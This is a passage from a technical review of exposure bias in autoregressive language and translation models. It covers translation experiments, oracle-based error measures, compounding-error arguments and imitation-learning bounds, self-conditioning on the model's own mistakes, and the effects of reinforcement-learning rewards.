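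The strongest evidence of harm from exposure bias came from translation, although Schmidt also thought translation was a poor place to look for it, because the source sentence guides what the model writes and makes the previous words less important.

### Do errors pile up toward the end of a translation?

Translations into English tend to be less accurate in their second half, and many researchers attributed this to accumulating errors. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* by training transformers to write sentences backwards. If accumulated errors were the main cause, the left half should then be less accurate, because the model writes it last.

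The table gives BLEU for each half of the sentence. The last two columns show how much each half improved when the researchers supplied the reference prefix at every step of the test.

| Translation | Direction of writing | Left half | Right half | Gain, half written first | Gain, half written last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | Forwards | 10.17 | 8.39 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| German–English | Backwards | 9.41 | 7.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
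| English–German | Forwards | 7.90 | 6.60 | 1.53 | 1.76 |
| English–German | Backwards | 7.11 | 6.45 | 1.92 | 3.60 |
| English–Chinese | Forwards | 7.41 | 5.91 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| English–Chinese | Backwards | 7.01 | 5.77 | 1.77 | 2.82 |
| English–Japanese | Forwards | 7.90 | 8.70 | 2.01 | 2.82 |
| English–Japanese | Backwards | 7.45 | 9.24 | 1.35 | 1.50 |

In English, German and Chinese, the left half of the sentence was better whichever direction the model wrote in, while in Japanese the right half was better. Wu and colleagues attributed this to grammar. English usually puts the main subject first and adds modifiers later, whereas Japanese puts the modifiers first, and the part with the clearer structure is easier to predict. Word statistics supported this explanation, since short word sequences were more frequent and more predictable in the left half of English, German and Chinese sentences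 than in the right half.

They still concluded that error propagation exists, because reference prefixes helped the half written last more than the half written first in every row. That inference is doubtful. He et al. used the German sentence "wir können das nicht einfach machen" to warn against this kind of comparison. A model might correctly translate it as "We can't just do that", but the reference is "It is impossible for us to do that". Supplying "It is" reveals which of several good translations will score well. A longer reference prefix reveals more, so the half written last would gain more even if the model's own errors never spread. The gains from reference prefixes are therefore weak evidence that error propagation occurs, though the backwards models are still good evidence that researchers had overstated it.

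### Translating unfamiliar text

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) looked for harm from exposure bias in cases where the source sentence is less useful to the model. They trained German–English transformers on medical texts and tested them on medical texts, IT manuals, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. They then trained the same models further with minimum risk training, which uses the model's own translations. Two native German speakers who had studied bilingually judged the translations, counting one as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

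With ordinary training, 1% to 2% of the translations of medical texts were hallucinations, compared with 33% to 35% for unfamiliar texts. The table shows the share for unfamiliar texts when beam search kept 1, 4 or 50 candidates.

| Training | Beam of 1 | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Then minimum risk training | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Maximum likelihood with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
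| Then minimum risk training | 24% | 26% | 32% |

The reductions at a beam size of 4 were statistically significant, based on 500 judged translations per system. BLEU on medical texts hardly changed, so a test on familiar material would not have shown the benefit.

One example suggests that the model followed its prefix instead of the source. It translated the German for "So hearken not to those who deny" as "Do not drive or use machines". "Do not" is a reasonable start, but in medical leaflets it often leads to a warning about driving. Teacher forcing could encourage this reliance on the prefix, because the prefix is always correct in training. The speech model of Bengio and colleagues had a similar fault when it relied on the previous label and neglected the sound.

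To test this explanation, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability the model gave to each word of the correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar texts, the teacher-forced model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that the two were about equally likely, so a hallucination did not become improbable once it had begun. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the two at later positions. The same pattern explains why larger beams made the translations worse. Larger beams keep more unlikely openings, and some of these lead to fluent medical sentences with a high total probability.

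This is the best early evidence that exposure bias harmed real output, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on the model's own prefixes. Minimum risk training also replaces the loss and makes bad translations less likely, and either change could reduce hallucinations. About four-fifths of the hallucinations remained. The extra training used only medical texts, so the model was still not trained on the prefixes it would write when translating the Koran.

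Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, directly measured how much a translation model relies on the prefix. Their method starts from the score of the model's most likely next word and works backwards through the network, dividing all of that score among the inputs at each layer. The shares of the source and the prefix sum to one.

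In English–French models, a fluent but unrelated prefix greatly reduced the source's share, even when the prefix was a single token. Minimum risk training made the models most resistant to this. However, replacing 10% of the prefix words with random ones during ordinary training and training on more data also increased the source's share. Neither of these last two changes uses the model's own text, which supports Schmidt's reading. In this test, the source had a larger share after the model's own prefixes than after reference prefixes, perhaps because machine translations are simpler and follow the source order more closely.

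So the over-reliance is real, but on ordinary text the model seldom writes a prefix bad enough to reveal it. He et al. even found that a German–English model forced to begin with three random words usually went on to translate much of the sentence, though they showed only a few examples. The source's share can also drop a lot without ruining the next word.

Researchers sometimes blamed exposure bias for errors it cannot explain. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training*, fine-tuned translation models on medical abstracts in which some English sentences contained a title in square brackets that was missing from the German. One model translated such a title as just "Zusammenfassung" ("Summary"). A variant of minimum risk training fixed this example, and the researchers called the error a form of exposure bias. But the error starts at the first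 word of the translation, which has no prefix, so an unfamiliar prefix cannot have caused it. The model had learned the error from mismatched sentence pairs, and removing the brackets from the source also seemed to help.

### Error measured against an oracle

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached a very different conclusion from He and colleagues about open-ended text. They compared a language model with an oracle $o$, a second model that stands in for the human writer. The error at each position is the forward KL from the oracle's next-token probabilities to the model's. They added it up twice over a text of length $l$, once along text from the oracle and once along text from the model:

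$$E(l) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim o}\big[\mathrm{KL}(o \,\|\, p_\theta)\big], \qquad R(l) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim p_\theta}\big[\mathrm{KL}(o \,\|\, p_\theta)\big], \qquad \text{excess} = \frac{R(l) - E(l)}{E(l)}$$

If the average error per token were 0.5 after the oracle's words and 0.8 after the model's own, the excess would be 60%. Without exposure bias, the excess would be zero at every length.

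The model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the oracle was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia. The model continued 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens each, producing texts of up to 512 tokens including the opening. The excess grew almost in proportion to length and depended heavily on the method used to choose each token.

| Choice of next token | Excess error | Repeated runs of four tokens |
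|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Sampling from the likeliest 94% of probability | 49% | 22% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling from flattened probabilities | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | | 3% |

Arora and colleagues used these results to explain how GPT-2 could have a respectable perplexity but still get stuck repeating one sentence. Perplexity is calculated only on human-written prefixes. It correlated almost perfectly with the model's error after the oracle's prefixes (0.9997), but much less with the model's error after its own prefixes (0.40). These correlations compare different lengths of text from one model, so they don't show that a model with better perplexity would have just as much added error when continuing its own text.

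Methods with more excess error generally produced more repetition, which the researchers took as evidence that accumulated error degrades text. But the repetition could instead cause the excess error. Greedy decoding could produce a loop, and a loop is a very strange prefix, on which the model's predictions are likely to differ from the oracle's.

### When the mismatch matters

Even with plain sampling, Arora and colleagues found an excess of 39%, while He and colleagues found 1% to 3% with a similar next-word measure. Part of the difference comes from the divergences they used. If a token's true probability is almost 1 and the model gives it 0.001, the KL divergence used by Arora and colleagues is about 6.9, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence used by He and colleagues cannot exceed 0.69. A few terrible predictions can therefore dominate the KL result but barely affect the Jensen–Shannon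 result. Arora and colleagues' texts were also up to five times as long.

The most important difference between the studies is probably how closely the model's training data matched the model it was compared with. He and colleagues trained their small model on text generated by the comparison model itself. Arora and colleagues used GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages, and compared it with an oracle specialised in Wikipedia. When GPT-2 drifted from an encyclopedic style toward that of a web page, its divergence from the oracle could rise even if the text was well written. The excess they measured therefore includes the effects of both exposure bias and a change of domain.

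The results are compatible because the effect of exposure bias depends on the decoding method and the task. Sampling produces prefixes that resemble the training data, so they do little harm, whereas greedy decoding and beam search can lead a weak model into text that no human would write. After a mistake in open-ended text, a model can simply move on. In translation it must return to the source, which it does least reliably when the source is unlike its training data.

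This suggests that training large language models on their own prefixes should matter most when they encounter situations unlike their training data. A chatbot answering an ordinary question has little to gain, but a small model trained on the long solutions of a much stronger one has more, because after its first mistake it has to solve the problem from a prefix unlike any in those solutions. The same goes for an agent several steps into an unfamiliar environment. If RL's advantage over SFT turned out to be just as large on familiar tasks, exposure bias would be a poor explanation for it.

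### Recent measurements

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives some support to this prediction, though mostly from small or specialised models. *DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) applied Arora and colleagues' measure to small student models trained to imitate larger teachers. Ordinary distillation on fixed texts left substantial exposure bias. The paper's own method reduced the bias by making the student's intermediate layers resemble the teacher's, without training on text generated by the student.

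They also compared the quality of the answers from a GPT-2 student with 120 million parameters. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference in the same order, and averaged the scores over five sets of instructions.

| Method | Texts used in training | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | Fixed | 17.20 |
| GKD | Student's own | 17.51 |
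| DistiLLM | Student's own | 17.88 |
| MiniLLM | Student's own | 21.32 |
| DistillLens | Fixed | 21.12 |
| DistillLens with MiniLLM | Both | 21.86 |

Two of the three methods that trained on the student's own text gained less than a point, and DistillLens nearly matched the best of the three without using such text. The methods also use different losses, so the table can't isolate the effect of the prefixes. It still shows that a student can improve a great deal without training on its own text, as Schmidt would have expected.

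In other work, the size of the effect varies with the task. *S²LMR* (2026) studies a system that retrieves a chain of passages from a long document. It reports that training on correct chains and training on the system's own noisy chains gave nearly the same accuracy at the document length used in training. On longer documents, the system trained on noisy chains got worse faster. This counts against a simple version of the prediction, because training on noisy chains did not help even when the documents were less familiar. Noisy chains may also make the supervision noisy, much as scheduled sampling produced misaligned targets.

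*Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable loss of quality when a model that cleans up recordings continues its own output instead of a correct prefix. The model predicts several audio tokens at each step, so at least one is more likely to be wrong. But some of the loss may come from losing the hint that the correct prefix gives at test time, which also confounded Wu and colleagues' results. In *MemDLM* (2026), the model fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Its error on its own half-finished text, relative to its error on half-masked human text, rose steeply over the rounds. A mismatch between training and use can evidently also harm models trained without teacher forcing.

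Measuring the harm in reasoning models is harder, because the stronger model that serves as the oracle may be unreliable too. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) describes a reversed exposure bias in the teacher, which has to judge text unlike anything it would write. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes a trade-off in which prefixes closer to the student's are more relevant to its mistakes, but the teacher's guidance on them is less trustworthy. Arora and colleagues' measure has the same problem, because the further a model strays, the more its measured error depends on an oracle judging unfamiliar text.

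## Must small errors compound over a long output?

Arora and colleagues found that GPT-2's excess error grew with the length of its text. A well-known argument holds that any model that writes one token at a time must go wrong in long outputs, but this follows only if the error rate does not fall and mistakes are permanent. Theoretical work from 2024 shows that teacher forcing does not necessarily make long outputs harder to get right. Experiments from 2025 still found that models often make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, except when they use reasoning trained with RL.

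### The argument that autoregressive models are doomed

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued at a New York University debate in March 2023 that the probability of a text being correct shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. In his summary, recorded in the Japanese notes *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, $e$ is the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, and a text of $T$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^T$.

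| Error rate per token | Correct after 100 tokens | Correct after 1,000 tokens | Length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,931 |

LeCun concluded that training can reduce $e$ but never remove the problem, and that language models would have to stop being autoregressive. He still called autoregressive models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

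In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that the same formula also gives the length a model can manage with a 50% chance of success. If $e$ is the error rate per step, that length is $\ln 0.5 / \ln(1-e)$, or about $0.69/e$. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a short test, but it makes the manageable length about ten times greater.

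The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, regardless of what came before. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Most tokens in a fluent text are nearly certain. If a 1,000-token answer contains only 20 real decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, and nothing else can go wrong, the answer is correct 82% of the time.

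The formula also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that a model reasoning step by step can reach a wrong answer and then revise it. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error and a 10% chance of correcting an existing one. The probability of being right at any given step then settles at $0.10/(0.10+0.01)$, or about 91%, however long the text gets. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, therefore accepts the algebra but treats it as an empirical question whether errors are independent and permanent in systems that check their output as they go.

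Some versions of the argument also assume that only one answer is correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state it this way in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. LeCun's version allows many correct answers, which makes $e$ smaller, but the decline is still exponential.

$(1-e)^T$ is the chance of making no mistake at all, so it assumes that every prefix is correct. Exposure bias concerns what happens after the first mistake, so it does not enter the formula. The probability would fall just as fast for a model trained entirely on its own text, if that model had the same $e$. Researchers in imitation learning had analysed what happens after the first mistake more than a decade earlier.

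### What a mistake costs afterwards

In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert, such as a human driver, from recorded demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound when the learner trains only on situations the expert reached. Let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1, and let the learner disagree with the expert with average probability $e$ in the expert's situations. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then:

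$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + eT^2$$

The learner has $T$ opportunities to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about $e$. After that, it may be in a state the expert never visited, which its training didn't cover, and it could incur the maximum loss at each of up to $T$ remaining steps. Multiplying the $T$ opportunities by the probability $e$ and the $T$ steps gives $eT^2$.

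Errors do compound this badly on some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite a case from Kääriäinen (2006) in which errors grow quadratically, and the same can happen with a simple text. Suppose the correct text is ABABAB..., and a model has learned to write the letter it did not just write. If it slips once, every later letter is wrong until it slips again. With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the expected number of wrong letters is 4.7, compared with 0.1 if a slip spoiled only one letter. After a single slip, a reader would notice only one repeated letter, so the amount of compounding depends partly on how the score counts errors.

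Ross and colleagues also proved a better bound for a learner with a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine the expert performing all $T$ steps, then the learner performing the first step and the expert the rest, then the learner performing the first two, and so on. Each change replaces one of the expert's actions with one of the learner's. The two actions differ with average probability $e$, and a difference costs at most $u$, so adding up the $T$ changes gives:

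$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uTe$$

DAgger has the expert label the situations the learner reaches, and it finds such a learner after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. If the expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to length. With $e = 0.001$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $u = 5$, the extra cost is at most 5, whereas the earlier bound of $eT^2$ is 1,000, which is equivalent to failure at every step. But if one mistake can ruin all the remaining steps, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than $eT^2$.

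The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because $e$ stands for different error rates in the two bounds. The right action may be harder to learn in the unusual situations a learner's own actions lead to, which would make DAgger's $e$ larger. Both results are also upper limits. Arora and colleagues showed that teacher forcing is equivalent to this kind of copying, and placed a language model's accumulated error between $eT$ and $eT^2$. Only measurement can show where a given model falls in that range.

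### When length carries no penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the quadratic penalty came from the way earlier researchers had analysed copying. They studied copying with the log loss, which is the loss used in teacher forcing. Let $R$ be the largest possible total reward, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$:

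$$\text{reward lost by copying} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the task does not appear in the bound. The older analysis counted errors at individual steps and assumed the worst possible outcome after each one. Foster and colleagues instead considered how often the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a complete output. This frequency is the same on the expert's path as on the learner's, because the paths are identical up to the first disagreement. Whatever happens after that, the loss of reward cannot exceed $R$. The log loss summed over a text is the maximum likelihood loss for the whole text, so minimising it directly limits how often complete outputs differ.

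This result is consistent with LeCun's algebra. He assumes $e$ stays fixed as texts get longer, whereas the theorem limits the error of the whole output, so $e$ has to fall as length grows. Suppose the theorem guarantees that 90% of outputs match the expert's, and that errors are equally likely at every step. Then $e$ is at most about 0.001 for outputs of 100 steps and 0.0001 for outputs of 1,000. $e$ can fall because longer demonstrations also give the learner more examples.

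The result depends on several conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert exactly. If even the best available model makes some errors at each step, the loss can again grow with length. A small student copying a much stronger model may well be in this position.
- The model must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. With separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with length, and so does the bound.
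- The total reward must not grow with length. A single reward for a correct answer satisfies this. With a reward of up to 1 at every step, $R$ equals the length and the loss can grow in proportion to it.
- The expert must be deterministic, which human writers are not. For a random expert, the guaranteed loss shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$, so reducing it tenfold can take 100 times as many demonstrations instead of 10. Length still carries no penalty if the total reward is fixed, but with a reward at every step the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length.

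Foster and colleagues also proved that no online method, meaning one that queries the expert during training as DAgger does, can improve on these guarantees in general, though online methods do have advantages in particular cases. In one two-step example, the expert's first action is very complicated and the correction at the second step is simple. A learner that only has demonstrations must master the complicated action, whereas DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction. In another example, learning how good each possible action is helps enormously, but only in situations the learner has reached itself. RL fine-tuning provides a rough version of that information, since it scores the model's own outputs. Foster and colleagues described some of these examples as contrived, and they measured success only by how closely a learner approaches the expert, whereas RL may surpass the expert.

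Foster and colleagues' experiments partly support the theory. Lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not noticeably increase the loss for networks that learned to copy a controller for a simulated walking robot or a player of an Atari game. But the loss did increase with length when a small transformer learned to close a series of nested brackets by copying another transformer, the expert. They attributed this to the expert's policy becoming more complex, and a rough measure of that complexity, based on the size of the expert's weights, did rise with length. The bracket task is the closest of their tasks to ordinary text, so the clearest support for the theory comes from tasks unlike writing.

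Researchers sometimes cite this work for the opposite conclusion. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* cites it to support an error bound that grows faster than output length. Such growth occurs in the cited work, but under narrower conditions, such as when the model has separate parameters for each step and every step has its own reward.

### A plan the model never learns

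Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that the debate about compounding errors leaves out a deeper problem, which is that teacher forcing can fail to produce a good next-token predictor in the first place. If a model predicts each token well and slips only occasionally, by contrast, a program can check its output and backtrack from mistakes.

The task uses a graph in which several separate paths lead out from one central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the model must write out the path between them. For example, the connections might be 5→2, 2→9, 5→7 and 7→4, with 5 as the start and 4 as the goal. The answer is 5, 7, 4, which is easy to find by working backwards because only 7 leads to 4 and only 5 leads to 7.

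Under teacher forcing, the model sees "5, 7" when it learns to predict 4, so it only has to look up where 7 leads. The same shortcut works for every node after the first choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Only the choice between 2 and 7 requires looking ahead, so once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to search only from that one token. If the search takes five operations with ten candidates for each, there are 100,000 combinations, and the model gets no partial credit for getting four operations right.

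They trained several models on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. The models included the pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On new graphs of the same size and shape, accuracy was about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of paths. A model would score the same by choosing a path at random. When they forced a model to start down a random path, it nearly always followed that path to the end, even if the goal was on another path.

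Two changes to training tested this explanation. Training the model to write the path backwards removed the difficult choice, and even models trained from scratch then solved the task. Hiding the correct prefix, so that the model had to predict every node from the prompt alone, removed the shortcut. Models trained this way solved some of the easier graphs, but in most cases they could not fit even the training data.

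Later work found other solutions. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that models solve the task reliably when they learn to predict masked tokens from varying parts of the text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept ordinary teacher forcing but inserted part of the later path into the training text as a hint. The order in which teacher forcing presents information therefore causes its failure on this task, and changing the data can be enough to fix it.

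Exposure bias cannot explain the failure, because the model goes wrong at its first choice, before it has written anything that could mislead it. A reward for reaching the goal may not help either, because it identifies the correct first node, which teacher forcing already provides as the target. The model lacks the steps that connect the goal to that node. If it could write out its reasoning before answering, it could work backwards from the goal, and RL might teach it to do so.

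### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task with many steps that required no planning. They gave the models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in this test, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

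The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not make later turns count as wrong. The error rate still rose as the task went on.

To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen proportion of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the text. It fell further as they added errors, an effect they called self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so scale largely solved the problem of length. Their accuracy still dropped when the history contained errors.

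This is strong evidence that a model's own mistakes can cause more mistakes, because the researchers changed the history directly. The cause may differ from the one proposed in 2015, which was that a model does badly after its own errors because such prefixes are unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model is continuing the pattern it sees, as it does when a prompt contains examples to follow. A list full of wrong sums probably does continue with more wrong ones, and a better predictor of text may reproduce that pattern more faithfully. If so, better generalization would not fix the problem, because the model would still predict likely text when the user wants correct text.

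Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL had trained these models to reason before answering, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that it may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. This fits Ranzato and colleagues' original case for RL, but the models may instead have avoided copying earlier mistakes because they did not use their earlier answers. The software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their previous answers in the reasoning the researchers inspected.

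Models without RL-trained reasoning also did better when they could see only the most recent turns, so ignoring earlier turns helps even without RL. Gemma 3 models only prompted to reason step by step still copied errors, which suggests that written reasoning alone is not enough. But their history also included flawed reasoning from earlier turns, which the Qwen3 models never saw. The experiments show that the complete reasoning system resists its own mistakes, but not how much of that resistance comes from RL.

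The models also had more trouble recovering from errors than the reply to LeCun might suggest. When prompted to check their earlier totals, Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for text. The same prompt hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single answer. Without it, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 could not add up more than about six numbers with 80% accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. The best models in 2025 therefore made few enough errors to produce outputs that LeCun's example of exponential decline would seem to rule out.

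### Long tasks for agents

Adding numbers is a clean test because every step has one right answer, which is rarely true of an agent searching the web or operating in a simulated home. Sinha and colleagues read through failed attempts at three agent benchmarks and estimated that the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. These figures are much weaker evidence than the addition experiment. An agent may repeat a bad action because it saw itself do so before or because it doesn't know what else to do, and we can't tell which from the record.

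Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, attribute failures in planning which software tools to use, and in what order, to exposure bias. The model first learns from correct plans by SFT and then writes its own. A frozen copy of the model, which also sees the subtasks and the correct plan, provides target probabilities for the next tool at each step of the plan the model wrote. This is on-policy distillation with a better-informed copy of the student as the teacher. The method produced more exactly correct plans than earlier methods and fewer that broke the rules about which tool can follow another. But it also gave each tool its own token and trained the model on the connections between tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training on the model's own plans.

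The gain in exactly correct plans can't come from better recovery either, because a plan with one wrong tool fails that test whatever the model writes next. On-policy training can raise the score only by making the first mistake less likely. Learning to recover could help an agent that runs each tool, sees the result and still has time to change course.

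## Did the reward teach the model anything, or only sharpen it?

Sequence-level training is supposed to work because the reward distinguishes better outputs from worse ones. In 2019, Choshen and colleagues gave every output the same reward, and their translation model improved as much as it did with an informative reward. They suspected that RL had mostly made the model more certain of choices it already favoured. Later work showed that an informative reward can teach a translation model a good deal when the material is new to it. Researchers then had much the same dispute about large language models. Short RL runs mostly make these models' existing abilities more reliable, while longer runs seem to go further.

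### A reward that is always 1

Choshen and colleagues trained a German–English transformer with maximum likelihood and then with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72.

Training with the real reward also reduced the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities from 3.45 to 2.82, so more of the probability was on the most likely tokens. The researchers called this the peakiness effect and suggested that it explained part of the gain. They also doubted the reward's role because subtracting a constant baseline, so that the expected reward was zero, stopped the model from learning, although centring the reward sped up learning in their simulations.

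Peakiness alone cannot fully explain a better score. Raising the probability of the most likely token doesn't change the output of greedy decoding, though it can change which candidate wins in beam search. Some tokens must also have changed rank. After training, the reference word ranked first somewhat more often and second less often, and the pattern was similar with the constant reward.

### How training without information sharpens a model

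With a constant reward, the average REINFORCE update is zero, which is also why subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the average update. But training computes updates from individual samples, and each of those updates still changes the model.

Suppose the model is undecided between "closed" and "shut", with a probability of 0.5 for each. It computes a score $\theta_j$ for every word and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j$. After sampling word $i$, REINFORCE with learning rate $\eta$ changes the scores by:

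$$\Delta\theta_j = \eta\, r\,\big(\mathbb{1}[j=i] - p_j\big)$$

With $r = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, sampling "closed" raises its score by 0.25 and lowers that of "shut" by 0.25, so the probability of "closed" becomes 0.62. If the model samples "shut" instead, that probability becomes 0.38. The average is still 0.5, but in both cases the model is more certain, and its entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.663. The reward does not counteract this drift. The steps also get smaller as the model becomes more certain, so once it almost always writes one of the words, it tends to keep doing so for a long time.

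If "closed" starts with a probability of 0.9, nine samples in ten raise its score a little, and the tenth lowers it by nine times as much. A run that samples each context only a few times will often produce only the small increases. Choshen and colleagues simulated single updates on next-token distributions from a translation model with a 30,715-token vocabulary. With a constant reward, updates raised the total probability of the ten most likely tokens far more often than they lowered it, and the average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85 in one step.

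Entropy does not always fall on average, however. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, analysed random rewards that average zero. If a model has two options and one has probability $p$, the average change in entropy for a small step has the opposite sign to:

$$1 + (1-2p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This expression is positive, so entropy falls, when the likelier option has a probability below about 0.824. Above that threshold, the expression is negative and entropy rises. The same threshold applies to the constant reward, because the average change in the scores is zero there too. When the model is very certain, the rare large corrections outweigh the frequent small increases on average, even though most individual updates still sharpen it.

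### Words that start too far down

An informative reward was also slow to change the model's initial ranking of tokens. In another simulation, Choshen and colleagues gave a reward of 2 for one target token, 1 for each of the ten tokens the model initially rated highest, and 0 for everything else. REINFORCE made the target the most likely token within 100,000 steps only if it started second. A target that started below fourth gained almost no probability even after a million steps, roughly the number in a real training run.

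The cause is a lack of exploration. A model has to sample a token before the reward can raise its probability, and a token with a probability of 0.001 comes up about once in 1,000 samples. Meanwhile, the model keeps sampling more probable tokens, which receive a smaller reward. When the real translation model did not rank the reference word first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time. The simulation therefore implied that RL could correct only a limited share of the model's errors.

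That conclusion was probably too pessimistic. The researchers counted only the reference word as correct, although a translation can often continue in several good ways. Their simulation also treated each choice separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for every choice, so what it learns from one sentence can help with another.

### A new domain

Choshen and colleagues applied RL to the same kind of text that the model was pretrained on, so there may have been little left to learn. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) pretrained a German–English model on a general collection from a 2015 translation workshop, then trained it on a new domain, translated talks. The table gives BLEU with a beam of 5, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the increase in the average probability of the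 most likely token.

| Training on the talks | BLEU | Rise in top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35 | |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | 115% |
| Self-training on the model's own translations | 20.35 | 99% |
| BLEU reward | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward with a baseline | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training | 27.08 | 104% |
| SFT on reference translations | 29.38 | 25% |

The constant reward increased peakiness the most but did not improve BLEU. Its BLEU score is identical to the starting model's at every beam size and doesn't vary between runs, which suggests that the researchers kept the starting model because training only made it worse. If so, the peakiness figure comes from a later point in training. With a lower learning rate, the constant reward raised BLEU by only 0.09 points.

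This is good evidence that the reward taught the model something. The constant reward and self-training used the same German sentences as the other methods, so exposure to the new material cannot explain the gains. Minimum risk training achieved three-quarters of the gain from SFT, although it received only scores and never trained on the reference translations. But it sampled five translations per sentence while the other RL methods sampled one, which may explain part of its lead over them.

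The baseline that had prevented learning in the earlier study now added almost two points. BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline the update makes every sampled translation more likely, including the bad ones. The baseline also helped move reference words up from the lowest ranks. Sampling at a higher temperature did too, because it flattens the probabilities and produces more varied translations. But more variety did not always improve BLEU, which fell from 22.62 to 21.58 at a temperature of 1.2 and rose to 23.82 at 0.8.

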